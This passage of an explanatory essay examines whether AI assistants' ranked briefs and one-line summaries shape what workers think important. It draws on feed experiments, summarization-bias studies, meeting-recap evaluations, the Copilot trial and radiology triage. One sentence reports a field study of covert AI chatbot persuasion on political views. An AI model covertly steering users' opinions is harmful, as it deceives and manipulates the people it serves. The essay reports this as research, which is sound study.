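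Two features of the Twitter experiment limit what we can infer about Dana. The researchers chose quiet weeks, when three articles face less competition, and they measured a national conversation in which each post can prompt others. A brief for one person doesn't spread that way. The effect also faded quickly, with page views of the articles falling by 95.7% between the first day and the sixth.

### Feeds on Facebook, Instagram and X

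A social media feed resembles an assistant's brief more than a news broadcast does, because software chooses items for each user individually. Researchers have tested feeds by switching this software off, reordering its output, and switching it on.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with a chronological feed, newest posts first, for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent far less time on the platforms than those who kept the usual ranking. On Facebook they saw 15.2% more political content and 68.8% more content from untrustworthy sources. But their political knowledge, positions on issues and hostility to the other party did not change significantly.

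The main outcomes were opinions, knowledge and participation, none of which shows what issues people thought most important. A user could have moved crime from fifth to first on their list of worries without changing their view of crime policy. The result is often cited as evidence that ranking does little, but these outcomes could miss such a shift.

For part of the study, the comparison group's feed was also unusual, so Guess and colleagues were comparing a chronological feed with a modified version of Facebook's algorithm. Facebook had made temporary emergency changes after the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud, according to *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024). UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) puts the number of emergency measures at 63,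 starting around early November.

*Science* published the criticism with an editorial and a reply from the original team. The study's independent rapporteur, Michael Wagner, told the journal's editor that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely, according to Courthouse News. The random assignment still makes the comparison fair for those months, but readers can't conclude from it that Facebook's ordinary algorithm shows people less misinformation than a chronological feed does. Trials of AI assistants in office software face the same problem, because a vendor can update the assistant partway through, and the researchers may not know.

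In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) built a tool that reorders a person's X feed as it loads, so that they did not have to depend on the platform. They tested it with 1,256 participants for 10 days during the 2024 presidential campaign, and *Science* published the study in 2025. An LLM identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party, and the tool moved them down for some participants and up for others. Feelings towards the opposing party shifted by more than two points on a 100-point scale, becoming warmer among participants who saw less of this content and colder among those who saw more.

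This is the feed experiment closest to what an office assistant does, because an LLM judged each item by its text and changed its position. After ten days, people's feelings about a party had shifted slightly. Because the posts were hostile and the experiment measured feelings, it shows how ranking can change exposure to emotional material, but not whether ranking changes which issues people consider important.

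*The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, published in *Nature* in 2026 by Germain Gauthier, Roland Hodler, Philine Widmer and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, reports an experiment that measured users' political priorities. The researchers randomly assigned about 5,000 active US users to spend seven weeks on either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. According to *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), a summary from Hodler's university, St. Gallen, people who were moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans stress. They also became more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, and their views on Ukraine moved towards the Kremlin's. The party they said they supported did not change.

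The change in policy priorities is the clearest sign of agenda-setting in any of the feed studies. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of ranking, however, because the algorithm also added posts from accounts that users did not follow, promoted right-wing activists and demoted traditional news outlets. Participants therefore saw different material, some of it openly persuasive. The experiment took place in 2023, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), so X's current algorithm may behave differently.

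Switching the algorithm off had no effect on political attitudes. The researchers' explanation is that users kept following the activist accounts it had recommended, so their chronological feeds also contained activists' posts.

This asymmetry limits what we can conclude from the Facebook and Instagram result. Guess and colleagues tested only the removal of the algorithm, and on X removal had no effect on attitudes even though introducing the algorithm did. People who have used a ranked feed for years may have friends, groups and habits that the ranking helped to form, and three months without it may not undo them. The platforms and years differ, so this explanation is possible but unproven.

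An employer who wants to know whether assistants influence priorities could give one to some new users and have others wait. This would have a better chance of detecting an effect than turning assistants off for a month, because existing users may keep the habits they formed with them. An employee who muted the maintenance channel in the spring because her assistant's brief seemed to cover it won't hear from that channel in the autumn just because the brief has stopped.

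### Moving the same text down the page

Feed experiments usually change many things at once. To isolate the effect of position, an experiment has to keep the text the same and change only where it appears. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) did this with 2,004 people, who viewed mock search pages on one of four debated issues. The AI summary appeared at the top of the page, in the middle of the results, or, for a control group, not at all. Half of the summaries stressed benefits and half stressed harms, and the other search results were the same for everyone.

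People's attitudes moved towards the view expressed in the summary, and they moved further when the summary was at the top of the page. Its placement made no significant difference to what people intended to do or which policies they supported. Each participant saw one page once, whereas Dana would see a ranked list every working day.

This experiment also measured attitudes, so it shows how position affects a message's persuasiveness and is only indirectly relevant to agenda-setting. Moving the summary changed its effect, which would not have happened if readers gave every part of the page equal attention. People probably give more weight to what they see first. A brief is designed to use that tendency, since it ranks Dana's messages so that she will deal with the top one first.

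### Voice assistants and election chatbots

There are fewer studies of assistants. Demonstrating a transfer of salience requires measuring both what the source emphasized and what its audience then thought important, and the two closest studies each measured only one of these.

For *Hey Google, What is in the News?*, Resendez and colleagues (2025) surveyed 352 people in the Netherlands in October 2021. Of these, 112 got their news mostly from the voice assistant Google Assistant, 126 from Facebook and 114 from the website of the public broadcaster NOS. Every day for a week, participants listed the five most important issues facing the country and the five most important in the news. The researchers sorted 3,965 answers into topics and events, then checked whether each answer was among the five most common that day.

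The researchers had predicted that people who used the NOS news website would agree most about what mattered, Facebook users least, and Google Assistant users somewhere in between. The data did not support this. Facebook and NOS users hardly differed, and Google Assistant users tended to agree least, both with participants as a whole and with each other. One possible reason is that the assistant chose news by location, language and other personal details, so its users had less in common.

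The participants had chosen their own channels, so people with unusual interests may have been more likely to ask a voice assistant for news. The Google Assistant users may also have read newspapers or watched television. Resendez and colleagues did not compare the answers with what Google Assistant had told each person, so they can't show that anyone's priorities came from it. Their result is still a reason to ask whether two planners with separate briefs would agree on the plant's main problems as readily as two who skim the same shared inbox.

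Geiß (2026) compared the issues, candidates and parties that AI chatbots emphasized during Norway's 2025 election campaign with those emphasized by search engines and news websites. For conventional questions, the chatbots stressed much the same issues and candidates as search engines and news sites did. The main difference was that the chatbots gave all the major parties roughly similar attention, while news outlets concentrated on the large ones.

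When a question included personal details such as the user's occupation or ideology, the chatbots' emphasis shifted significantly to issues and parties specific to that question. Geiß also ran a small survey of voters and concluded that chatbots had little influence on the campaign as a whole because few people used them for this purpose and most of those who did asked conventional questions.

At work, the assistant always has personal details about the user, which was the exception among the Norwegian voters. Dana doesn't have to mention that she is a maintenance planner, because the assistant has read her job title, her calendar and years of her mail. This might help her, since a brief for a maintenance planner ought to stress maintenance. But it also means that two employees who ask "What matters today?" can get different answers, and neither would know which of their details made the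 difference.

An assistant can personalize its emphasis without trying to persuade anyone, and deliberate persuasion may even be the weaker influence. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which covert persuasion by an AI chatbot had a small but statistically significant effect on a single low-profile issue, where the researchers expected attitudes to be easy to move. They note that chatbots can be highly persuasive once a persuasive conversation begins, but that such conversations are rare in ordinary use. A morning brief reaches Dana every day with its items already ranked, whether or not she starts a conversation.

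### What has to hold at work

None of these studies took place in an office. Their results carry over to Dana only if six premises hold.

1. Dana reads the brief regularly. This is likely if she relies on it to start the day, and she need not read it closely. The television viewers paid only sporadic attention, and those who remembered more stories did not change more. But many people who set up an assistant, Muse included, don't use it every day.

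2. The brief keeps stressing the same topics. The television groups saw a one-sided selection for several days, and the Twitter discussion faded within a week of the articles. A brief that simply follows events will stress complaints one day and safety the next, with no lasting pull in either direction. It is more likely to affect Dana's priorities if it has a consistent leaning, for example towards messages that contain a date or a sum of money, like most of those in Anthropic's sample brief. Contracts would then outrank faults every week.

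3. The brief's order differs from the order that Dana would get from other sources. This is the premise that deadlines and managers threaten most. A shutdown that starts on the 14th goes to the top of her list whatever the brief says, and if her manager opens every Monday meeting with safety, she knows that safety comes first. An assistant that ranks the shutdown and the safety items highest is then reflecting her priorities. The brief has more scope with matters that have no date and no sponsor, as the news articles did in quiet weeks. The valve is one of these.

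4. Dana doesn't argue back. She knows her equipment, and she can dismiss a badly ranked item about a pump as quickly as the well-informed viewers dismissed a weak news story. She knows less about customer complaints and hiring, so she has less reason to doubt the brief when it puts those first. A planner in their first month would have little defense on any topic. But even an expert can object only to what the brief contains. Dana might think "that pump can wait", but she can't have a similar thought about a note she has never seen.

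5. A change in what seems important changes what Dana does. Most of these researchers relied on questionnaires, although King and colleagues counted posts and the X experiment recorded which accounts people followed. At work, people don't freely choose how to spend all their time. Suppose that deadlines and her manager fix 30 of Dana's 40 hours a week. The brief can then influence only the other ten, and if it moves a fifth of those, the effect is two hours. That sounds small, but looking into a recurring fault is just the sort of job that nobody schedules, so it has to fit into those ten hours.

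6. Dana's colleagues don't cancel the effect. Viewers in the television experiment watched with strangers, while Dana works with people who have their own view of the plant. A technician who has freed the same valve three times can walk into her office and say so, and one conversation may outweigh a month of briefs. This protection weakens if her colleagues rely on similar assistants. If the technician's supervisor and the production manager also start each day with complaints and contracts at the top of their briefs, Dana will hear the same priorities in the corridor as she read on her screen, and she'll take their agreement as confirmation.

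## Summaries and the details they leave out

Even when the valve reaches the top of Dana's brief, she learns about it from one line that an LLM wrote. A whole thread doesn't fit in one line, so the LLM has to frame the matter by keeping some details and dropping others. Agenda-setting researchers also call this attribute agenda-setting or second-level agenda-setting.

### One thread, four summaries

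Suppose twelve messages discuss when to repair the valve. Ten propose deferring the work to the planned shutdown, six weeks away. Two object that the valve might not close in an emergency. Nobody has made a decision. An assistant could reduce the thread to any of these lines:

| Line in the brief | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| "Most messages favor deferring the valve repair." | Omission: the line is true, but the objection is missing |
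| "The team agreed to defer the valve repair." | Omission and distortion: a majority view has become a decision |
| "The team agreed to defer the valve repair after a vendor inspection." | Omission, distortion and invention: no message mentions an inspection |
| "Most messages favor deferring the valve repair; two object that it may not close in an emergency." | Nothing: the objection survives |

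A summary can omit something the source contains, distort it (for example, by making it sound more certain or more general), or invent something the source doesn't contain. Dana could catch the invented inspection by searching the thread for it, but if the summary omits an objection, she has nothing to search for.

The objection can change Dana's decision. Suppose repairing the valve now costs $20,000 more than waiting, and a failure before the shutdown would cost $400,000. Repairing now is cheaper on average if the chance of failure is above 20,000/400,000, or 5%. If Dana reads only that the team agreed to defer, she might put the chance at 2%, for an expected loss of $8,000, and wait. If she also reads the objection and raises her estimate to 10%, the expected loss is $40,000 and she schedules the repair.

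If a twelve-word summary gave each of twelve messages equal space, the two raising the objection would get about two words, too few to preserve it. The other ten may also come from three people who want to avoid a stoppage, and the two from the only technician who has handled the valve. A good summary has to weigh how much a point matters, and the number of messages is a poor guide to that.

LLMs seem to serve minority views less well. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 1,000 opinions on each of two public questions and asked participants whether they considered their view a minority one. Every model's summary represented the minority opinions less well than the others. Overall measures of quality can miss this. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) cites earlier work in which summaries were close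 in meaning but still left out minority viewpoints. Twelve messages are far easier to summarize than 1,000 opinions, and a current LLM would probably keep a safety objection in a paragraph-long summary, but it is more likely to leave the objection out of a one-line summary.

### Where in the thread a point appears

An objection comes after the proposal it answers and often draws replies, so it tends to sit in the middle of a thread, where an AI summary may miss it. In *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025), LLMs extracted evidence from long documents to support their summaries, and all the models without special training neglected evidence from the middle. The reference summaries drew evenly on the whole document in all but one collection, where they drew more on the end.

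*ARC* (2025) found the same U-shaped pattern in summaries of long legal cases. The models favored the start and end, while the reference summaries followed no fixed pattern of position. In the study's other collection, the important arguments were near the positions the models favored, so the bias did less harm.

The apparent size of the effect depends on how it is measured. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compared the meaning of each summary with three sections of its source. Average similarity to the beginning was 0.828 to 0.860, compared with 0.822 to 0.842 for the middle. Only 4% to 8% of summaries of news interviews and product reviews were clearly more similar to the beginning. But measuring similarity in overall meaning can miss omissions. A summary of Dana's thread could leave out the objection and still resemble every part of the thread, since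 all twelve messages are about the same valve.

The order of the source documents can also make a summary favor one group of people over another. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) describes an experiment in which Olabisi and Agrawal ordered tweets by the writers' dialect, and the summaries could favor whichever group came first. An assistant that reads the day shift's messages before the night shift's might similarly favor the day shift. Training a model on shuffled documents can reduce the bias, but in the evidence-extraction study it also lowered the quality of the evidence and citations.

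### Claims that grow in the retelling

Peters and Chin-Yee, in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries from 10 LLMs with the scientific texts they summarized. They looked for three ways a conclusion could become broader. A finding about a specific number of people could become a claim about people in general, a past-tense result could move into the present tense, or a description could become a recommendation. A note about a valve could change in all three ways, from "stuck twice on last week's cold nights" to "sticks in cold weather" to "should be replaced before winter."

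Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one such broad conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. When the prompt told the model to avoid inaccuracies, the count rose to 80. With the same instruction, DeepSeek's count rose from 46 to 87, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. A worker who types "be accurate" into an assistant's settings therefore can't rely on it to reduce broad conclusions. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, was more reliable. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at 0 than at 0.7, but an office assistant's vendor usually controls that setting.

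Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the LLM summaries with expert-written ones from NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The expert summaries were not significantly broader than the original articles. The odds that a summary contained a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for LLMs as for experts. If half of the expert summaries had contained one, for example, about 83% of the LLM summaries would have.

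A broader claim can still be correct, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge which of the broader claims the evidence supported. For Dana, "sticks in cold weather" might even be more useful, since it describes the pattern she needs to notice, but it leaves out that the pattern rests on two nights. The newer models in this study, tested in March 2025, tended to overgeneralize more than the older ones from 2024. Claude's models overgeneralized least in both periods, so a model's maker mattered as well as its age.

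### What journalists found in news answers

The largest test of how AI assistants handle current information is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and rated 2,709 answers. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy problems at 20% and missing context at 14%.

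Missing context is the category closest to the valve objection. Asked what China exports, Copilot cited an article about a radio debate but gave only one of the two opposing views. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events, or about 11%. According to the source, researchers had enough information to investigate only 29 of the 219, and climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86%. Copilot had significant context problems in 23% of its answers, compared with about 10% for each of the other assistants. The Swedish broadcaster SVT suggested that this was because Copilot gave the shortest answers, so a five-line brief may also leave out important context.

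These journalists were judging how rivals for their audience used their reporting, and they knew which assistant had written each answer. Gemini also raised the overall figure considerably, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers. Answering a question from the web is harder than summarizing a thread, because the assistant first has to find the right sources. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%. In July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), the EBU was still citing the 2025 figures, which predate the current models.

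### Meeting recaps and newer models

Engineers at Cisco, which sells the Webex meeting software, tested office summaries more directly. Zhong, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline*, had three OpenAI models summarize 114 meetings: 34 city council sessions, 22 private company meetings and 58 White House press briefings. For each meeting they built a reference list of points and decisions, with about 26 items on average. They then checked each summary against the list, counting the points it missed and the claims it got wrong.

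| Model | Points missed per meeting | Claims per summary | Claims judged inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.3 | 28.2 | 12.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.2 | 37.3 | 16.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.2 | 40.5 | 18.0 |

The newer and larger models left out much less, partly because they wrote more. The share of inaccurate claims did not fall, however, and differences in accuracy between models were not statistically significant. Most of the claims judged inaccurate were details that the reference list didn't contain, and only about 1% contradicted it. Many of the unlisted details were probably true but missing because the list was too coarse, especially for the press briefings, where all the models scored worst on accuracy.

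Zhong and colleagues later repeated the test without the press briefings, adding the full GPT-4.1 and the newer GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 covered 87.5% of the points and GPT-4.1 covered 79.4%, but their accuracy was nearly identical, at 74.5% and 73.9%. For the private company meetings, which are most like Dana's, GPT-5.4 covered 92.0%, less than the 95.7% that the older GPT-5.1 covered in the first test.

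Newer models omit less and add about as much unsupported detail as older ones, but the evaluation has a major limitation. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 drafted the reference lists and also judged the summaries, and people reviewed the lists only for the 22 private meetings. If both models overlook a quiet objection when drafting a list, a summary that leaves it out isn't penalized.

General scores can also hide errors about who said what. *OSynth* (2026) tested meeting assistants on 238 meetings, giving them progressively more background from the workspace. The extra context mainly helped them identify speakers, numbers and task owners correctly, but the usual scores, in which an LLM grades the whole summary, reflected little of that improvement. Dana would weigh an objection from the plant's safety engineer differently from one raised by a new trainee.

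### Why omissions escape the checkers

Vendors can't pay people to read every summary, so they often have another LLM compare the summary with its source. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on notes that AI tools write from doctor-patient conversations. The study used 500 pairs of notes, identical except that one note in each pair had a fact omitted, added or altered. A judge that guessed would score the flawed note lower half of the time. Across eight designs, the LLM judges did so for 79% to 94% of the additions and alterations but only 50% to 63% of the omissions.

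Fox and colleagues say omissions are hard to detect because there is no text to point at when something is missing. Rewording the judge's instructions or taking several votes did not solve the problem. Having an LLM first list the facts in the conversation and then check the note for each one helped, but the better of two methods still flagged only 37% of the notes with an omission, and it also flagged 6% of the sound ones.

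Omissions are the main kind of error in these notes, making up 54% to 86% of all errors in three human audits cited by Fox and colleagues. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and Seddighzadeh, 2026) describes a tool that suggests facts missing from AI summaries of hospital stays. Two clinicians reviewed its suggestions for 25 admissions and found an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary, counting any that at least one of them confirmed. A hospital record is much longer than an email thread, so Dana's brief won't have the same rate.

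Listing the facts first also helps a model write summaries. In *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE*, Kirstein, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had an LLM extract and rate the facts in a meeting before writing the summary. This lowered the scores for omission and invention by two points out of five. The method would help Dana only if the model rated the objection highly.

### How an accurate summary moves its readers

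An omission or a change of emphasis matters only if it affects what readers think. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested this at Yale with 1,912 Americans in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. Each participant read two short texts, one about a 1919 general strike in Seattle and one about 1968 student protests over the representation of minorities in university teaching. The researchers randomly assigned participants either Wikipedia's text or one of three summaries by GPT-4o, a model from 2024. One summary came from an ordinary request and the others from instructions to take a liberal or a conservative view. All were factually accurate. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

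Readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47 and readers of the ordinary AI summary averaged 3.57, a small difference equivalent to one reader in ten moving one step along the scale. Readers of the liberal summary averaged 3.67, and readers of the conservative one averaged 3.36.

The evidence that ordinary summaries affect opinions is less firm than the headline suggests. When Shu and colleagues looked at liberal, moderate and conservative readers separately, the ordinary summary had no significant effect on any group, and a further analysis moderately favored there being no effect. The deliberately liberal summary influenced all three groups. Comparing the AI's text with Wikipedia's also shows only that they led to different opinions, not which one was slanted.

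The researchers chose events that few people know about. In *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026), Karell said that well-known events such as the September 11 attacks would probably have shown no effect, because people already hold firm views on them. Dana has firm views on valves in general, but she first learns of this week's thread from the brief. Karell also suggested that small effects might accumulate over many uses of a chatbot, but nobody has tested this yet. The Yale experiment showed that emphasis can shift political opinions without any false statement, but it did not test how much emphasis would shift a decision about a repair.

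### Whether readers open the original

A link to the thread would protect Dana if she clicked on it. The best data on such clicks come from web searches. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analyzed the browsing of 900 US adults who agreed to be tracked in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, and about 18% of these produced an AI summary. When there was a summary, people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits and on a source cited in the summary in 1%. When there was no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits. They ended their browsing session on 26% of the pages with a summary and 16% of the others.

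The summaries may not have caused the whole difference. Google showed them mostly for long searches and questions, which a sentence or two can often answer, so many of those users might not have clicked even without a summary. Pew also identified the summaries by running the same searches again in April, and the results may have changed by then.

*Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. This is higher than Pew's 1% but compatible with it, because someone who clicks once a month can truthfully say that they click.

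If Dana opened the source behind 1% of the lines in her five-item brief, she would open one every 20 working days. She will surely open more than that, since she has to reply to some of the messages and would have to explain a mistake about a valve. But she will choose which sources to open by reading the summaries. "Two object that it may not close in an emergency" gives her a reason to open the thread, while "the team agreed to defer" makes the matter seem closed. She may therefore be least likely to check the worst summaries.

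Checking also takes time. Journalists in the news test reported that verifying a single answer could take several hours, though Dana would need only a few minutes to check a thread of twelve messages.

### Colleagues leave things out too

People also write bad summaries. A colleague's recap of a meeting may cover what the colleague cared about, and many threads never get a recap at all. Fox and colleagues audited 98 notes that clinicians had written for two public collections of consultations. Every note differed from the conversation in at least one way that mattered, and the average was 10.7 such discrepancies per note in the first collection and 7.1 in the second. Missing facts were the most common kind in the first collection. The audit was strict, because a doctor may have good reason to leave a fact out of a short note, but it shows that human summaries are not a perfect standard for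 comparison.

The expert summaries in Peters and Chin-Yee's study barely broadened the original claims, which is evidence on the other side. But specialists wrote them for publication, with more time and care than a planner typing a recap after a meeting. Neither study compared an assistant with ordinary colleagues on the same office threads.

Comparing assistants' summaries with recaps written by colleagues would settle most of the argument. Independent judges would read a sample of real threads and meetings in full and list the points that mattered, including any objections, before seeing a summary. They would need written criteria for importance. When Fox and colleagues had two LLMs grade the importance of medical details without written criteria, their agreement was 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Written criteria raised agreement between graders to 0.66. A colleague who took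 part in the discussion would then write a recap in the time people normally have for one, and the assistant would write one of the same length. The judges would count the missing and altered points in each without knowing who wrote it.

A third group should skim the thread themselves, as Dana did before she had an assistant. Each group should then decide whether to repair the valve now or wait, because leaving the objection out of a summary is worse than leaving out five trivial points.

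Even if an assistant and Dana's colleagues left out details equally often, the colleagues would leave out different ones because they have different concerns. The technician's recap would keep an objection that the production manager's might drop. An assistant that tends to lose minority views would lose them in everybody's recap. Dana also knows her colleagues. If the production manager, who has wanted to put off the repair since the spring, writes that the team agreed to defer it, she will probably call the technician before believing it.

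## What studies of workplace tools have measured

Most studies of AI tools in real workplaces measure whether the tools save time. To find out whether an assistant sets Dana's agenda, a researcher would need to know which matters she noticed, which she missed and what she decided as a result. If Dana saves ten minutes by reading ten fewer messages, her time record would be the same whether she skipped ten newsletters or nine newsletters and the valve note.

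### Priority Inbox at Google

The earliest figures are for Priority Inbox, the Gmail feature that scored each email by how likely the user was to act on it. Aberdeen and colleagues compared Google employees who used it with others who received similar volumes of mail. The roughly 2,000 users spent 6% less time reading mail overall and 13% less reading unimportant mail.

The engineers mention no random assignment, so employees presumably chose whether to use the feature. Those who did may already have been faster readers or more determined to spend less time on email. Comparing people with similar volumes of email removes only one difference between the groups.

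The percentages also don't show how the time spent on important mail changed. If unimportant mail took up 46% of reading time, a 13% cut there would account for the whole 6% saving. If its share was smaller, users must have spent less time on important mail too, but the engineers did not publish the share. If they judged importance as their system did, the unimportant mail would include any valve note that Dana never opened.

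Google publicly reported a larger figure in *A Priority Inbox update* (Takacsi-Nagy, 2010), which said that typical users spent 15% less time reading email than Gmail users without the feature. The post doesn't mention adjusting for how much mail each group received. Priority Inbox users also spent 43% more time on important mail than on unimportant mail, but people without the feature probably do something similar, and the post gives no figure for them.

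### Copilot in 66 companies

Microsoft ran a much stronger test of Copilot. Companies could buy only a small number of licenses at launch, so Microsoft's researchers had a group of very large firms assign some of them at random. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 6,000 workers at 56 firms. A later paper on the experiment, *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), covers 7,137 workers at 66 firms. Collab365's *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week* summarizes a 2026 update of that paper. The three analyses give different figures for the time saved each week.

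| Analysis | What it timed | Saving for everyone offered Copilot | Saving for those who used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dillon and colleagues | Reading emails | 12 minutes (7%) | 31 minutes (18%) |
| *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* | All time in Outlook | 1.3 hours | 3.6 hours (31%) |
| 2026 update, according to Collab365 | All time in Outlook | 1.4 hours (12%) | About 2 hours (17%) |

The first analysis counted only the time people had a received email open, about 2.8 hours a week in the control group. The later analyses counted everything people did in Outlook, which took 11.7 hours a week before the trial.

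The figures for users also depend on who counts as a user. The researchers took the average saving across everyone offered Copilot and attributed all of it to users, assuming that a license had no effect on anyone else. A saving of 1.29 hours for everyone offered Copilot and 3.56 for regular users implies that about 36% were regular users. The update counts the 80% who used Copilot at all, which divides a similar total among more people. The average saving across everyone offered Copilot doesn't depend on this assumption, and it hardly changed between the two versions.

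Workers with a license saved time partly by opening fewer emails, about nine fewer a week out of 164. At roughly a minute each, those nine would account for most of the 12 minutes saved on reading. Managers saved time mainly by opening fewer emails, while other staff mainly spent less time on each one.

Dillon and colleagues concluded that Copilot helped people sort their mail effectively and did not make them inattentive. Their evidence is that people with a license replied to almost as many conversations as the control group (13.3 a week against 13.5) and replied 18 minutes sooner. This is reasonable evidence about mail that needs a reply, but the technician who reported Dana's valve isn't waiting for one, so Dana's reply count would be the same if she never opened the note.

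To protect privacy, the researchers saw no message content, so they can't say what the nine emails were about. They also can't distinguish a worker who missed a message from one who read Copilot's summary of it. In Dana's case, they couldn't tell whether she had read one line about the valve or never heard about it.

The trial measured one thing close to attention, which the researchers call concentration time, meaning blocks of at least 30 minutes in the working day without any Outlook activity. Regular users gained almost four hours of it a week, but the data don't show what they concentrated on. Their time in Word and in Teams meetings did not change significantly, and they did not complete significantly more documents.

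Employees may not spend the time they save on work. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed a representative sample of Korean workers and estimated that generative AI cut working time by 3.8%. The time saved had almost no correlation with changes in output, because workers took most of it as leisure on the job. A survey is weaker evidence than Microsoft's trial, and this one covers AI tools of all kinds. Still, an employer can't assume that employees will use an hour saved on email for unscheduled work, such as fixing a recurring fault.

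The Copilot trial provides limited evidence about Dana's brief for two reasons. First, Dillon and colleagues think the time savings came from email summaries and search, which people choose when to use. Assistants that send briefs unprompted came later. Second, few of the participants' colleagues had Copilot. Even among workers with an above-average number of Copilot users around them, only 37% of close colleagues had a license, so the trial couldn't show what happens when a whole plant starts the day with similar briefs.

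### What happens to the rest of the queue

Unlike offices, radiology departments record when each scan arrived, when a radiologist reported on it and what it showed. Many departments work through scans in order of arrival. AI software can examine each image first and move suspicious ones up the list, but the other patients then wait longer unless the radiologists also work faster.

*Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues, 2020) simulated using AI to sort the X-rays waiting for radiologists at a university hospital in Hamburg, based on the hospital's records of how quickly X-rays arrived and were reported on. In the simulation, AI sorting cut the average wait for a report on a pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung, the most urgent finding) from 80.1 minutes to 35.6. The average wait for normal X-rays rose from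 80.2 minutes to 113.9.

The simulated radiologist worked at the same speed either way, so total waiting time did not change. Normal X-rays were 31% of the total and waited 33.7 minutes longer on average, so the other 69% must have waited about 15 minutes less on average (33.7 × 0.31 / 0.69).

That may be a good trade, since a healthy patient can usually wait half an hour. But the software missed 18% of pneumothoraxes and left them behind everything it had flagged, and the longest wait for one rose from 890 minutes to 1,178. When the threshold was lowered so that the software missed only 5%, the longest wait was 1,293 minutes, because it also flagged 20% of the X-rays without a pneumothorax. A simpler remedy, moving any X-ray that had waited too long to the front of the queue, cut the longest wait to 979 minutes and raised the average by only about three minutes.

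Dana's valve note resembles a missed pneumothorax, because in both cases the software rated something urgent as routine. The mistake can delay a patient's report by hours, but a radiologist eventually reads every X-ray. Dana never reaches the end of her inbox, so she might never read the note.

Studies in working hospitals have recorded times for both the cases that AI marked as urgent and the rest. *Advanced machine learning in action* describes software that checked 347 routine head scans for bleeding in early 2017 and marked 94 as urgent. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in the Diagnosis and Management of Stroke*, a review, gives figures for BriefCase, a commercial product that does the same job. *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software for intracranial haemorrhage* (Zia, Fletcher and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of BriefCase at a trauma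 hospital in Melbourne. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in Singapore that combined AI sorting of chest X-rays with AI drafting of the reports.

The table gives times in minutes. Where there are two numbers, the first is without the software and the second is with it.

| Study | Flagged or urgent cases | Other cases |
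|---|---|---|
| *Advanced machine learning in action* (median) | 19 | 512 |
| Stroke review, BriefCase (average) | 73 | 132 |
| Baltruschat and colleagues, simulation (average) | 80 → 36 | 80 → 114 |
| Zia and colleagues (average) | 67 → 80 | 91 → 133 |
| Sridharan and colleagues (average) | 711 → 42 | 826 → 88 |

Without an earlier figure for comparison, we can't tell from the gap between 19 and 512 minutes whether the software slowed down the scans it left alone. The software caught 70% of the bleeds and 60 of its 94 upgrades were correct, which implies that it left about 26 patients with bleeding in the routine queue.

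In Melbourne, reports took longer for both groups after the software arrived, but the software probably wasn't the cause. It didn't reorder the queue, its flags appeared in a separate window on shared computers, and nine of the 26 radiologists who answered a survey never used it. Zia and colleagues also compared July and August with November and December, and a department's workload can change between seasons. Comparing a company's email figures before and after it introduces an assistant presents the same difficulty.

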